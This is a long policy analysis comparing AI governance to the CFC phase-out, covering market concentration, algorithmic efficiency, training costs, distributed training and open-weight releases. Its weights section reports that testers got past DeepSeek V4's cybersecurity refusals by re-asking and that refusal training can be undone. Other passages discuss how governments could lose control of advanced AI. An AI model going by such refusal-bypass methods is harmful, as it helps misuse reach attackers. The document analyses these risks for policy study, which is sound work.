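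If Epoch AI is right about distillation, the Chinese developers depend partly on the American ones, whereas a Chinese CFC plant in 1990 would have run just as well if DuPont had closed. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing better models, Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose a source of training data and proven ideas, and their progress would probably slow. It would not stop, because they have their own researchers and chips, and they would catch up further with every month of an American pause.

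### More companies but only one more government

The revenue figures show how differently entry looks when one counts companies and when one counts governments. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $105 billion a year between them, and the six Chinese developers add $11 billion:

| What is counted | HHI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic alone | 5,280 |
| The same two and six Chinese developers | 4,350 |
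| The same eight, grouped by government | 8,280 |

The calculation leaves out Google and all other developers. Sales understate the position of the Chinese companies, which are much closer to the American ones in ability than in revenue. But even if the two countries had equal shares, the index by government would be 5,000, nearly twice the figure for CFC production in 1986 with the European Community counted as one producer.

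A Chinese developer six months behind the American ones is enough to limit a plan that relies on the United States regulating its own companies, because American rules could then delay a dangerous capability by only about half a year. Some accounts go further and suggest that American control is ending. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter and could turn American models into expensive niche products. OpenRouter is an unusual market, however, because most people who use Claude do not go through it.

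The change is smaller for a plan that relies on a treaty. The number of governments that have to agree rises from one to two, and both have authority over their developers' offices, staff and data centres. Wu and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the Chinese job postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Two governments is also fewer than the four members the Montreal Protocol needed to cover 91 per cent of CFC production, but agreement is difficult because China is the United States' main rival.

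The CFC entrants wanted money and access to export markets, which a treaty could provide. Chinese AI companies want the same things. *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, that Americans misunderstand these companies and that profit drives them. MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China, which exposes it to foreign trade rules as China's refrigerator makers were in 1990. Z.ai's share was only 9.8 per cent.

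Buying the companies out would cost far more than it did with CFCs. Chinese enterprises received somewhat more than a billion dollars from the Multilateral Fund over several decades. Investors reportedly value DeepSeek alone at $74 billion, because they expect growth that a treaty would prevent. Unlike China's refrigerator makers, a frontier developer would also have no substitute to sell. Lee's point therefore explains what the companies want, but not whether anyone could afford it or what their government wants.

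### Developers in other countries

Frontier AI models still come from two countries, the United States and China, whereas 22 countries produced CFCs in 1986. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, an early 2026 article, describes a ranking in which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI held the top places, with open models from Alibaba, Z.ai and other Chinese companies not far behind. Rhodium Group likewise calls the United States and China by far the largest players in the industry.

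Several other countries also have AI developers. Mistral in France is the best known in Europe, although Epoch AI counts it among the companies with relatively little computing power. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, LG and Naver in South Korea, and Sarvam in India also train large models. None of these developers has a model near the American or Chinese frontier.

A lack of chips does not fully explain the absence of frontier developers from third countries. About 18 per cent of recent AI computing power is outside the United States and China, compared with 10 per cent in China. Dozens of countries share that 18 per cent, and some of it belongs to American cloud companies. But Moonshot and DeepSeek reached their position with a small part of China's share, so a country such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could probably assemble enough hardware. China also has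 large numbers of trained researchers, a home market in which Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users, and several developers that learn from one another. These advantages take longer to acquire than chips. A third country's entry is therefore possible but not imminent, unless better methods make it much cheaper.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require permission for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). According to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), China would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could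 also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The exceptions are large. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

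The commerce ministry cited misuse as one reason, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and said it wanted to keep AI under human control. Commercial and strategic motives could explain the draft at least as well. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. In June, the US Commerce Department had made a similar move, asking Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models, a restriction the department later lifted.

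With CFCs, China had no technology of its own to withhold. In AI, the Chinese government is treating the country's technology as something to protect, which makes it less likely to give it up for money. The October draft rules could also help an agreement, because a government that licenses the release of its largest models can legally block one. But the rules exempt technology that is already public, so they would not cover the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July.

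## Algorithmic efficiency and the number of possible developers

As methods improve, AI developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, so a company too small to build a dangerous model today may be able to build one in a few years. A small CFC maker could also improve its process and undercut its competitors, but it still had to produce as many tonnes as a large maker to do the same damage.

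Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new method reaches the same test score with a fifth of the operations, efficiency has risen fivefold. The developer can then train an equally capable model for less money, or a better one for the same price.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from a better architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, in which each word can draw directly on any earlier word. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that this change alone cut the computing power needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50.

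Training methods have improved too. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on a larger model. Two years later, while developing a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. A developer who switched from the first rule to the second got a better model without buying more chips.

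Better data may matter more than better model recipes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined the public model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of the same years. At 10^19 operations, a very small scale, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 data came from the whole web, filtered by software that had learned which pages make a model better. The experimenters warn that large models may gain less from filtering because they have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

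Distillation from a stronger model can save even more computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing power. The 3 per cent excludes the computing power used to train the stronger model, so distillation is much more useful for catching up than for moving ahead.

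### The halving time

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the computing power needed for a fixed capability after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start and h is the halving time in months. Ho and others (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of about 8 months. Over three years that gives

2^(36/8) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

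so a developer would need one twenty-third of the original computing power. Their range was wide. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives it as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a three-year reduction of anywhere from 6-fold to 256-fold.

Most estimates from 2025 are at least as high. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, gives a main estimate of 6 times.

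The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to restrict advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper identifies the models that reached it with less computing power than any before them, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The weighted average is a 60-fold reduction per year. The method relies on very few models at each level, and Epoch AI notes that it occasionally produces absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold reduction per year.

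Two estimates from late 2026 are lower. Tadepalli pools four earlier studies and gets 2.5 times a year, but gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. The small-scale experiment on data and recipes found 1.57 times.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Halving time (months) | Reduction over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | 18 | 4× |
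| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9 | 16× |
| Ho and others (2024) | 2.8× | 8 | 23× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 | 216× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 1,000× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 | 216,000× |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The lowest figure covers publicly known methods at small scale, and the highest includes whatever a follower can do to catch up. The faster estimates are more relevant to who could reproduce an existing capability, because a follower can use distillation and data tailored to the task. Epoch's range is 2 to 50 times a year. A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems reasonable for 2026, though nobody has good public data on the later stages of training, which account for much recent progress.

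### Who could afford the run

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum at the usual precision, and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of that size then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

which would cost about $139 million. The same capability would later cost much less:

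| | Today | In three years, 8-month halving | In three years, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Rent | $139 million | $6.1 million | $139,000 |
| H100s needed for 100 days | 29,000 | 1,280 | 29 |

Nobody has a list of the organisations that could pay each amount, but company sizes give a rough guide. In many countries, the number of companies above a given size roughly doubles when that size halves. If AI budgets follow the same rule, and the nine American companies with enough hardware and the six leading Chinese developers can afford the run today, a 23-fold fall in cost would raise the number that can afford it from 15 to about 340. A 1,000-fold fall would raise it to 15,000, though a shortage of skilled people would limit the number of developers long before money did.

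Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the $6.1 million would fall to $2.2 million over three years. The paper also reports that training an image-recognition model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

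### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues point out that better efficiency has two effects. More organisations can reach a given capability (the access effect), and every organisation, including the largest, can reach a higher capability with the same budget (the performance effect).

Their model has three kinds of developer: large investors at the frontier, secondary companies with substantial budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. To put numbers on it, suppose that a capability needs 10^26 operations today and that no budget changes:

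| Developer | Budget (operations) | Wait with 8-month halving | Wait at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | 10^26 | none | none |
| Secondary company | 10^24 | 4.4 years | 2 years |
| Small group | 10^22 | 8.9 years | 4 years |

All three eventually get the capability, but by then the large investor has more advanced ones. Its actual lead would be longer than the table shows, because frontier budgets are growing. Computing power for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

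A follower can keep a constant distance if its own budget grows as quickly. Let R be the leader's advantage in computing power, g the yearly growth of both budgets and m the yearly gain in efficiency. The follower's delay in years is

delay = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln m)

With R = 10 and g = 5, the delay is about 10 months if efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year and 7 months if it improves by a factor of 10. CAISI measured a gap of 8 months for DeepSeek V4, and the best-documented Chinese start-ups have about a tenth of Anthropic's computing power or less. The match is partly luck, because total spending is an imperfect guide to the size of a training run. Still, ordinary efficiency gains and growing budgets can explain most of the gap, even though it looks small for a tenfold difference in hardware.

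A follower whose budget did not grow would fall much further behind. If it had a tenth of the leader's computing power and the halving time were 8 months, it would reach today's frontier in 27 months. By then, the leader would be using about 350 times as much computing power as the follower.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Computing power at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while efficiency gains shared by the whole field amounted to a factor of 7.5. Efficiency gains can therefore help many more developers reach last year's capability without letting any of them overtake the leaders.

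### Which hazards spread

Whether a constant lead in computing power still matters depends on what one measures. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that small and large developers would converge, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which includes those three among its authors, limits the conclusion to abilities that have an upper bound.

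Take two models, one of which makes half as many errors as the other. On the scaling laws that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the computing power. If a task consists of n steps and the model fails at each with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about

n = ln 2 ÷ ε ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

steps. Now let both models improve tenfold while the ratio between them stays the same:

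| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps correct, now | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Longest task, now | 35 steps | 69 steps | 34 steps |
| Steps correct, later | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| Longest task, later | 347 steps | 693 steps | 346 steps |

The gap in single-step accuracy between the models nearly disappears, but the gap in the length of task they can complete grows tenfold. People who need one step done correctly will soon have no reason to pay for the stronger model, but those who need a long project done will still want it. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer's extra strength is worthless in games against people, but it still lets the supercomputer beat the phone.

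The access effect matters most for hazards with a fixed threshold. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the damage it makes possible does not depend on how far it trails the leading model. Each developer that crosses the threshold is another that a government has to control. Pilz and colleagues add that some dangerous models can be built without a large developer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and resembles tools that could help design biological weapons, took about 10^20 operations to train. At the rate assumed above, one H100 could do that in three days.

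The performance effect matters most where success depends on outperforming a rival, as in military competition or attacks on well-defended networks. These dangers remain limited to the few developers with the most computing power, so a rule for those developers would cover such dangers. Leaders can also use their advantage for defence, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this fails where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

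Loss of control over a very capable AI system involves both effects. Such a system would probably appear first at the frontier, where few developers have to be stopped. But if they recognised the danger and halted, others would reach the same point later. In the example with a tenfold advantage, the follower would catch up 27 months after the leaders halted if its budget stayed constant and efficiency kept improving at the 2024 estimate, or after 12 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year. A growing budget would shorten both periods.

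### Whether small developers get the same gains

The calculations so far assume that a new method helps a small developer as much as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this when they tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and others estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers first trained small transformers with and without each of the main innovations. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

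They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to a typical large model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 to everything else:

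352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first two factors make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both increase with model size. On this view, much of the apparent progress came from developers using a few good ideas at larger scale. Developers with little computing power gained far less and may also struggle to discover such ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A researcher with a few chips might discard the method after seeing only the smaller gain.

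The evidence has two weaknesses. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the calculation for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out distillation and most improvements in data, which help small models a great deal. Mertens and colleagues found that the least computing power any major developer used to reach a low score (15 per cent) on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years. When smaller developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

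The "small" runs in these experiments are also far smaller than what a regulator would call small. A run of 10^16 operations takes an H100 about 25 seconds. A company that spends $6 million can perform more than 300 times as many operations as the 2023 model for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the full gain. If they are right, scale dependence keeps hobbyists away from the frontier for longer but does little to stop a medium-sized company.

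### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a cheap, strong model. Epoch AI gives the length of its final training run as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

Many news reports treated this figure as the cost of developing the model. It covers the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, further training on longer texts, and a short final stage that taught the model to answer well. DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the training of a separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the final stage. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million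 to buy at an assumed $30,000 each, or eleven times the reported figure.

The $5.6 million is therefore roughly the cost of repeating the run for a company that already had the recipe, data, staff and access to the chips. A new company with $6 million could not have produced DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek published much of the recipe, so the next company needed fewer failed experiments.

The run was also less of a break with the trend than it seemed. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per active parameter and token:

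6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

GPT-4, which came out 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, six times as many. If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, it should fall over that period by a factor of 2^(21/8), which is also about six. DeepSeek-V3 was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so the real gain was somewhat larger, but still well within the range of the newer estimates. DeepSeek also doesn't stand out in the data of Mertens and colleagues. After allowing for size and release date, they estimate that it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models.

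### Training across many sites

Even a training run that needs thousands of chips might escape notice if a developer could divide it among many small sites, but slow connections between the sites make this difficult. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, and a step takes seconds or less. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each exchange involves about 20 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

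With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the sites average their changes, and the sites compress the data they send. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens at sites across three continents. The largest publicly known training run over the internet by early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula used for DeepSeek-V3, that run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of DeepSeek's run and less than a two-hundredth of the largest training runs.

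Large developers also divide training between data centres, but each of their sites is big enough for an inspector to find. A hidden run at the frontier would need hundreds of times more computing power than volunteers have assembled so far. However, more efficient algorithms shrink the run that someone would have to hide to reach a fixed capability. If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, a group able to repeat the Covenant run could match today's frontier in about five years. If it falls tenfold each year, the group could do so in a little over two.

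*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs, and that dangerous runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10^24 operations in 2023. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, the limit would have to be 4.4 × 10^22 three years later to catch the same capability. Thirteen H100s can perform that many operations in 100 days.

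The extreme case in *The Closing Window* is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics card. Control through computing power would then probably be impossible. A good card can perform about 3 × 10^21 useful operations in a year. If the dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today, efficiency has to improve about 32,000-fold before one card could train the model in a year. That would take ten years if the operations needed halve every 8 months, or four and a half years if efficiency improves 10-fold each year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would take longer, because a run on one card is too small to get the full benefit of the best methods.

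## Closing a CFC plant and recalling a released model

A CFC factory was a fixed site that needed regular deliveries of raw materials, and shutting it down ended its production of CFCs. A data centre that trains AI models is also a fixed site, but shutting it down has no effect on models whose weights the developer has already published.

### How China and India shut their CFC plants

By 1997 China and India made almost half of the world's CFCs. Two years later both agreed to end production in return for money from the Multilateral Fund. According to edie, an environmental news site, the Fund's committee approved $150 million to close every CFC plant in China over ten years. Relative to China's output in 1997, this came to

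$150 million ÷ 50,324 tonnes ≈ $2,980 per tonne

or about $3 for each kilogram of yearly production. CFC-12 cost about $2 a kilogram in China in the mid-1990s, so the payment was worth roughly a year and a half of sales. It could be this low partly because the Montreal Protocol would have ended the business in 2010 anyway.

Production had to fall well before that date. China made about 50,000 tonnes, so the Protocol's partial cuts limited it to about 25,000 tonnes in 2005 and 7,500 in 2007. The Chinese government enforced these limits through production quotas.

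The World Bank managed the programme for the Fund. In its earlier projects in China, it had paid companies one at a time. According to the World Bank (2014), this was slow and costly, and it gave the government no control over the national total, because one maker could stop while another expanded. From 1997 the Bank dealt with whole industries instead, beginning with halons. Every year it invited companies to bid for contracts by stating how much they would phase out and at what cost. It chose those that asked for the least money per kilogram and paid them according to results. Each industry had its own monitoring system, which included checks that companies had dismantled old equipment rather than just switched it off.

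On 1 July 2007 China closed its last six CFC plants, two and a half years ahead of the deadline. Global Policy Forum notes that the authorities had already shut 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, so the two industries had about 37 plants in all, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. The Fund's grants for the whole programme came to $440 million, most of which went to other industries, including the far more numerous companies that used the chemicals.

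India's agreement took longer to negotiate. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India had asked for $250 million, that the World Bank had estimated the cost at $179 million, and that the Fund approved $82 million for four companies after four years of debate. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* says that production was at most 22,588 tonnes in 1999 and had to end in 2010. India therefore received about $3,630 per tonne, a fifth more than China. From August 2000, Indian law set yearly limits for the makers, with a quota system and penalties for exceeding a quota. If 22,588 tonnes is close to India's baseline, the Protocol allowed about 11,300 tonnes in 2005 and 3,400 in 2007.

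With India's agreement in place, 71 per cent of CFC production in developing countries and the former Eastern bloc had a closing date. The Fund could reach this point by bargaining with a few governments, which had to supervise only a few dozen factories.

### New CFC-11 after 2012

After 2010, any substantial CFC-11 emissions should have come from old products and declined every year. Instead, emissions began to rise in 2013.

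Scientists noticed because they continually measure the air at remote sites around the world. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 1.9 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so the amount in the air would shrink at that rate if nobody released any more. A slower decline shows how much people are still releasing:

emissions = amount in the air × (natural loss rate − observed rate of decline)

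*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives the observed decline as 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012 and 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018. The air contains roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, so the formula gives emissions of about 58,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period and 74,000 in the later one, a rise of 16,000. The report's more careful calculation gives a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

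The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which meant that most of the new CFC-11 came from the north. To locate the source more precisely, researchers used stations directly downwind of industrial regions, such as Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju. When polluted air passes a station, they can use a computer model of the winds to estimate where the pollution began. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 60 per cent of the global increase. The margin of error on that share is 40 percentage points, so eastern China could account for between a fifth and all of the increase. Few parts of the world have stations downwind of their industrial regions, and nobody knows where the rest came from.

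Someone was making new CFC-11, most probably for insulating foam. Leaks from old products could not explain the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, its main raw material, also rose in eastern China, from 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, and later fell back.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that illegal production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to emissions from 2012 to 2019. They get the lower figure by assuming that emissions would otherwise have continued along their earlier trend, and the higher one from engineers' estimates of how much old products should have leaked. That averages 15,000 to 55,000 tonnes a year, or 1 to 5 per cent of world CFC production in 1986. The makers must have produced more than was emitted, because much of the gas stays in the foam for years.

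Researchers announced the rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2018. That September, a Chinese vice-minister, Zhao Yingmin, promised inspections to stop the illegal production and use of the chemical, according to *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019). By 2019, global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes, returning to their level of 2008 to 2012, and eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall. The timing makes enforcement the most likely cause. The episode will probably delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to three years in the Antarctic ozone hole.

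Closing the registered plants had therefore not made CFC production impossible. The process was old, the ingredients could be bought, and a new maker needed only a buyer and a place to work unobserved. But an illegal plant has to keep running to supply its customers, and its product eventually leaks into air that scientists measure. It took about five years to detect the illegal production, and the government could then act against these producers as it had against the legal ones.

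### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still watch for misuse, ban customers, strengthen the safeguards or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Anyone can then keep a copy on a private machine that nobody monitors.

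Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo this with a little further training. Sometimes the user doesn't even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4 refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Copying costs almost nothing. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, a common compressed format, the file is 550 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes

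550 × 8 ÷ 1 = 4,400 seconds

or about an hour and a quarter. The new owner can pass on an identical copy in the same time.

If a government shut down a developer the day after it published a model's weights, the company could not make its next model, but others could keep using and improving the current one. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its published model, Kimi K3, additional training. Any other organisation with enough chips and skill could have trained Kimi K3 further, whether or not Moonshot still existed.

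### How long a capability stays behind closed doors

The strongest models are closed, so new capabilities usually stay under some company's control until open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no clear trend since 2024. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

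Before that, the gap was much wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives the best model of each period 100 points. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in its period, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, just below GPT-4o's 95.5.

Other measurements from 2026 mostly give longer lags than Raschka's:

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Field | Lag |
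|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the best | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The May figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the October figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the American government's figure from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, while the other figures suggest the reverse. The disagreement comes partly from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret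 questions. AISI's range has a similar explanation, since GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short exercises and almost 7 months behind on long simulated attacks, which require a model to sustain a plan over dozens of steps.

For the most dangerous abilities, a reasonable estimate is that an open-weight equivalent comes out half a year after a closed model.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because the model could carry out complex hacking tasks by itself. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar strengths. In the meantime, the organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The lag of about five months gave defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic could not extend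 it by keeping its own model closed.

### The CFCs in old foams and refrigerators

Closing a CFC plant did not recall the CFCs it had already made, so a plant and a released model differ less than they seem to. By the time China shut its last six plants, CFCs from decades of production were in building insulation, refrigerators and air conditioners all over the world. Scientists call this stock the bank. For CFC-11 alone, Chipperfield and colleagues cite one estimate of up to 1,475,000 tonnes in 2018 and another of between 900,000 and 2,300,000. Both estimates exceed or come close to a year's production of all CFCs at the 1986 rate.

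Nobody could order this gas back to the factory. But the bank gets smaller by itself, because each tonne can escape only once. Emissions in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes. If all of this came from a bank of 1,475,000 tonnes, and the same fraction leaks every year, the time for half of the bank to disappear is

ln 2 ÷ (52,000 ÷ 1,475,000) ≈ 20 years

or between 12 and 31 years for the other estimates. Owners can shorten this by having the gas collected and destroyed when they scrap a refrigerator. Only new production can enlarge the bank. The illegal makers may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to it in eastern China.

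Using a copy of a model's weights does not consume it, and if every holder but one deleted the file, the remaining holder could restore all the other copies within days. Deleting half the copies would therefore achieve almost nothing, unlike a campaign to collect old refrigerators, which does some good even if it finds only half of them.

In one respect, though, the CFC bank is worse, because foam leaks on its own, while a model on a disk does no harm until somebody runs it. An old model may also become less dangerous as the world adapts. If software companies have repaired every flaw that GLM-5.3 can find, a copy of it is of little use to an attacker. But adaptation does not help with hazards that have no repair, such as instructions for making a poison, which will work as well in ten years as they do today.

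### The hardware needed to run a copy

Someone who wants to use a large model needs more than the file, and this is the best reason to think that governments could still control a released one. The weights have to fit in the memory of the machine that runs them:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, that is

10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes = 500 gigabytes

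An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 6.25 chips. In practice a user would run the model on a standard server with eight chips, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At 16 bits per parameter, the precision at which developers have often published weights, the same model would need 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 chips.

Few people own eight H100s, but renting them costs $16 an hour at $2 per chip. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, enough for 2.5 million eight-chip servers. Export controls can keep a country from getting hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are much less useful for stopping someone who needs eight.

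A patient user might do without accelerators altogether. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If ours uses 50 billion, the machine has to read 25 gigabytes of weights per token. An ordinary server without any AI chips, with 400 gigabytes of memory bandwidth per second, could therefore produce at most

400 ÷ 25 = 16 tokens per second

which is faster than most people read.

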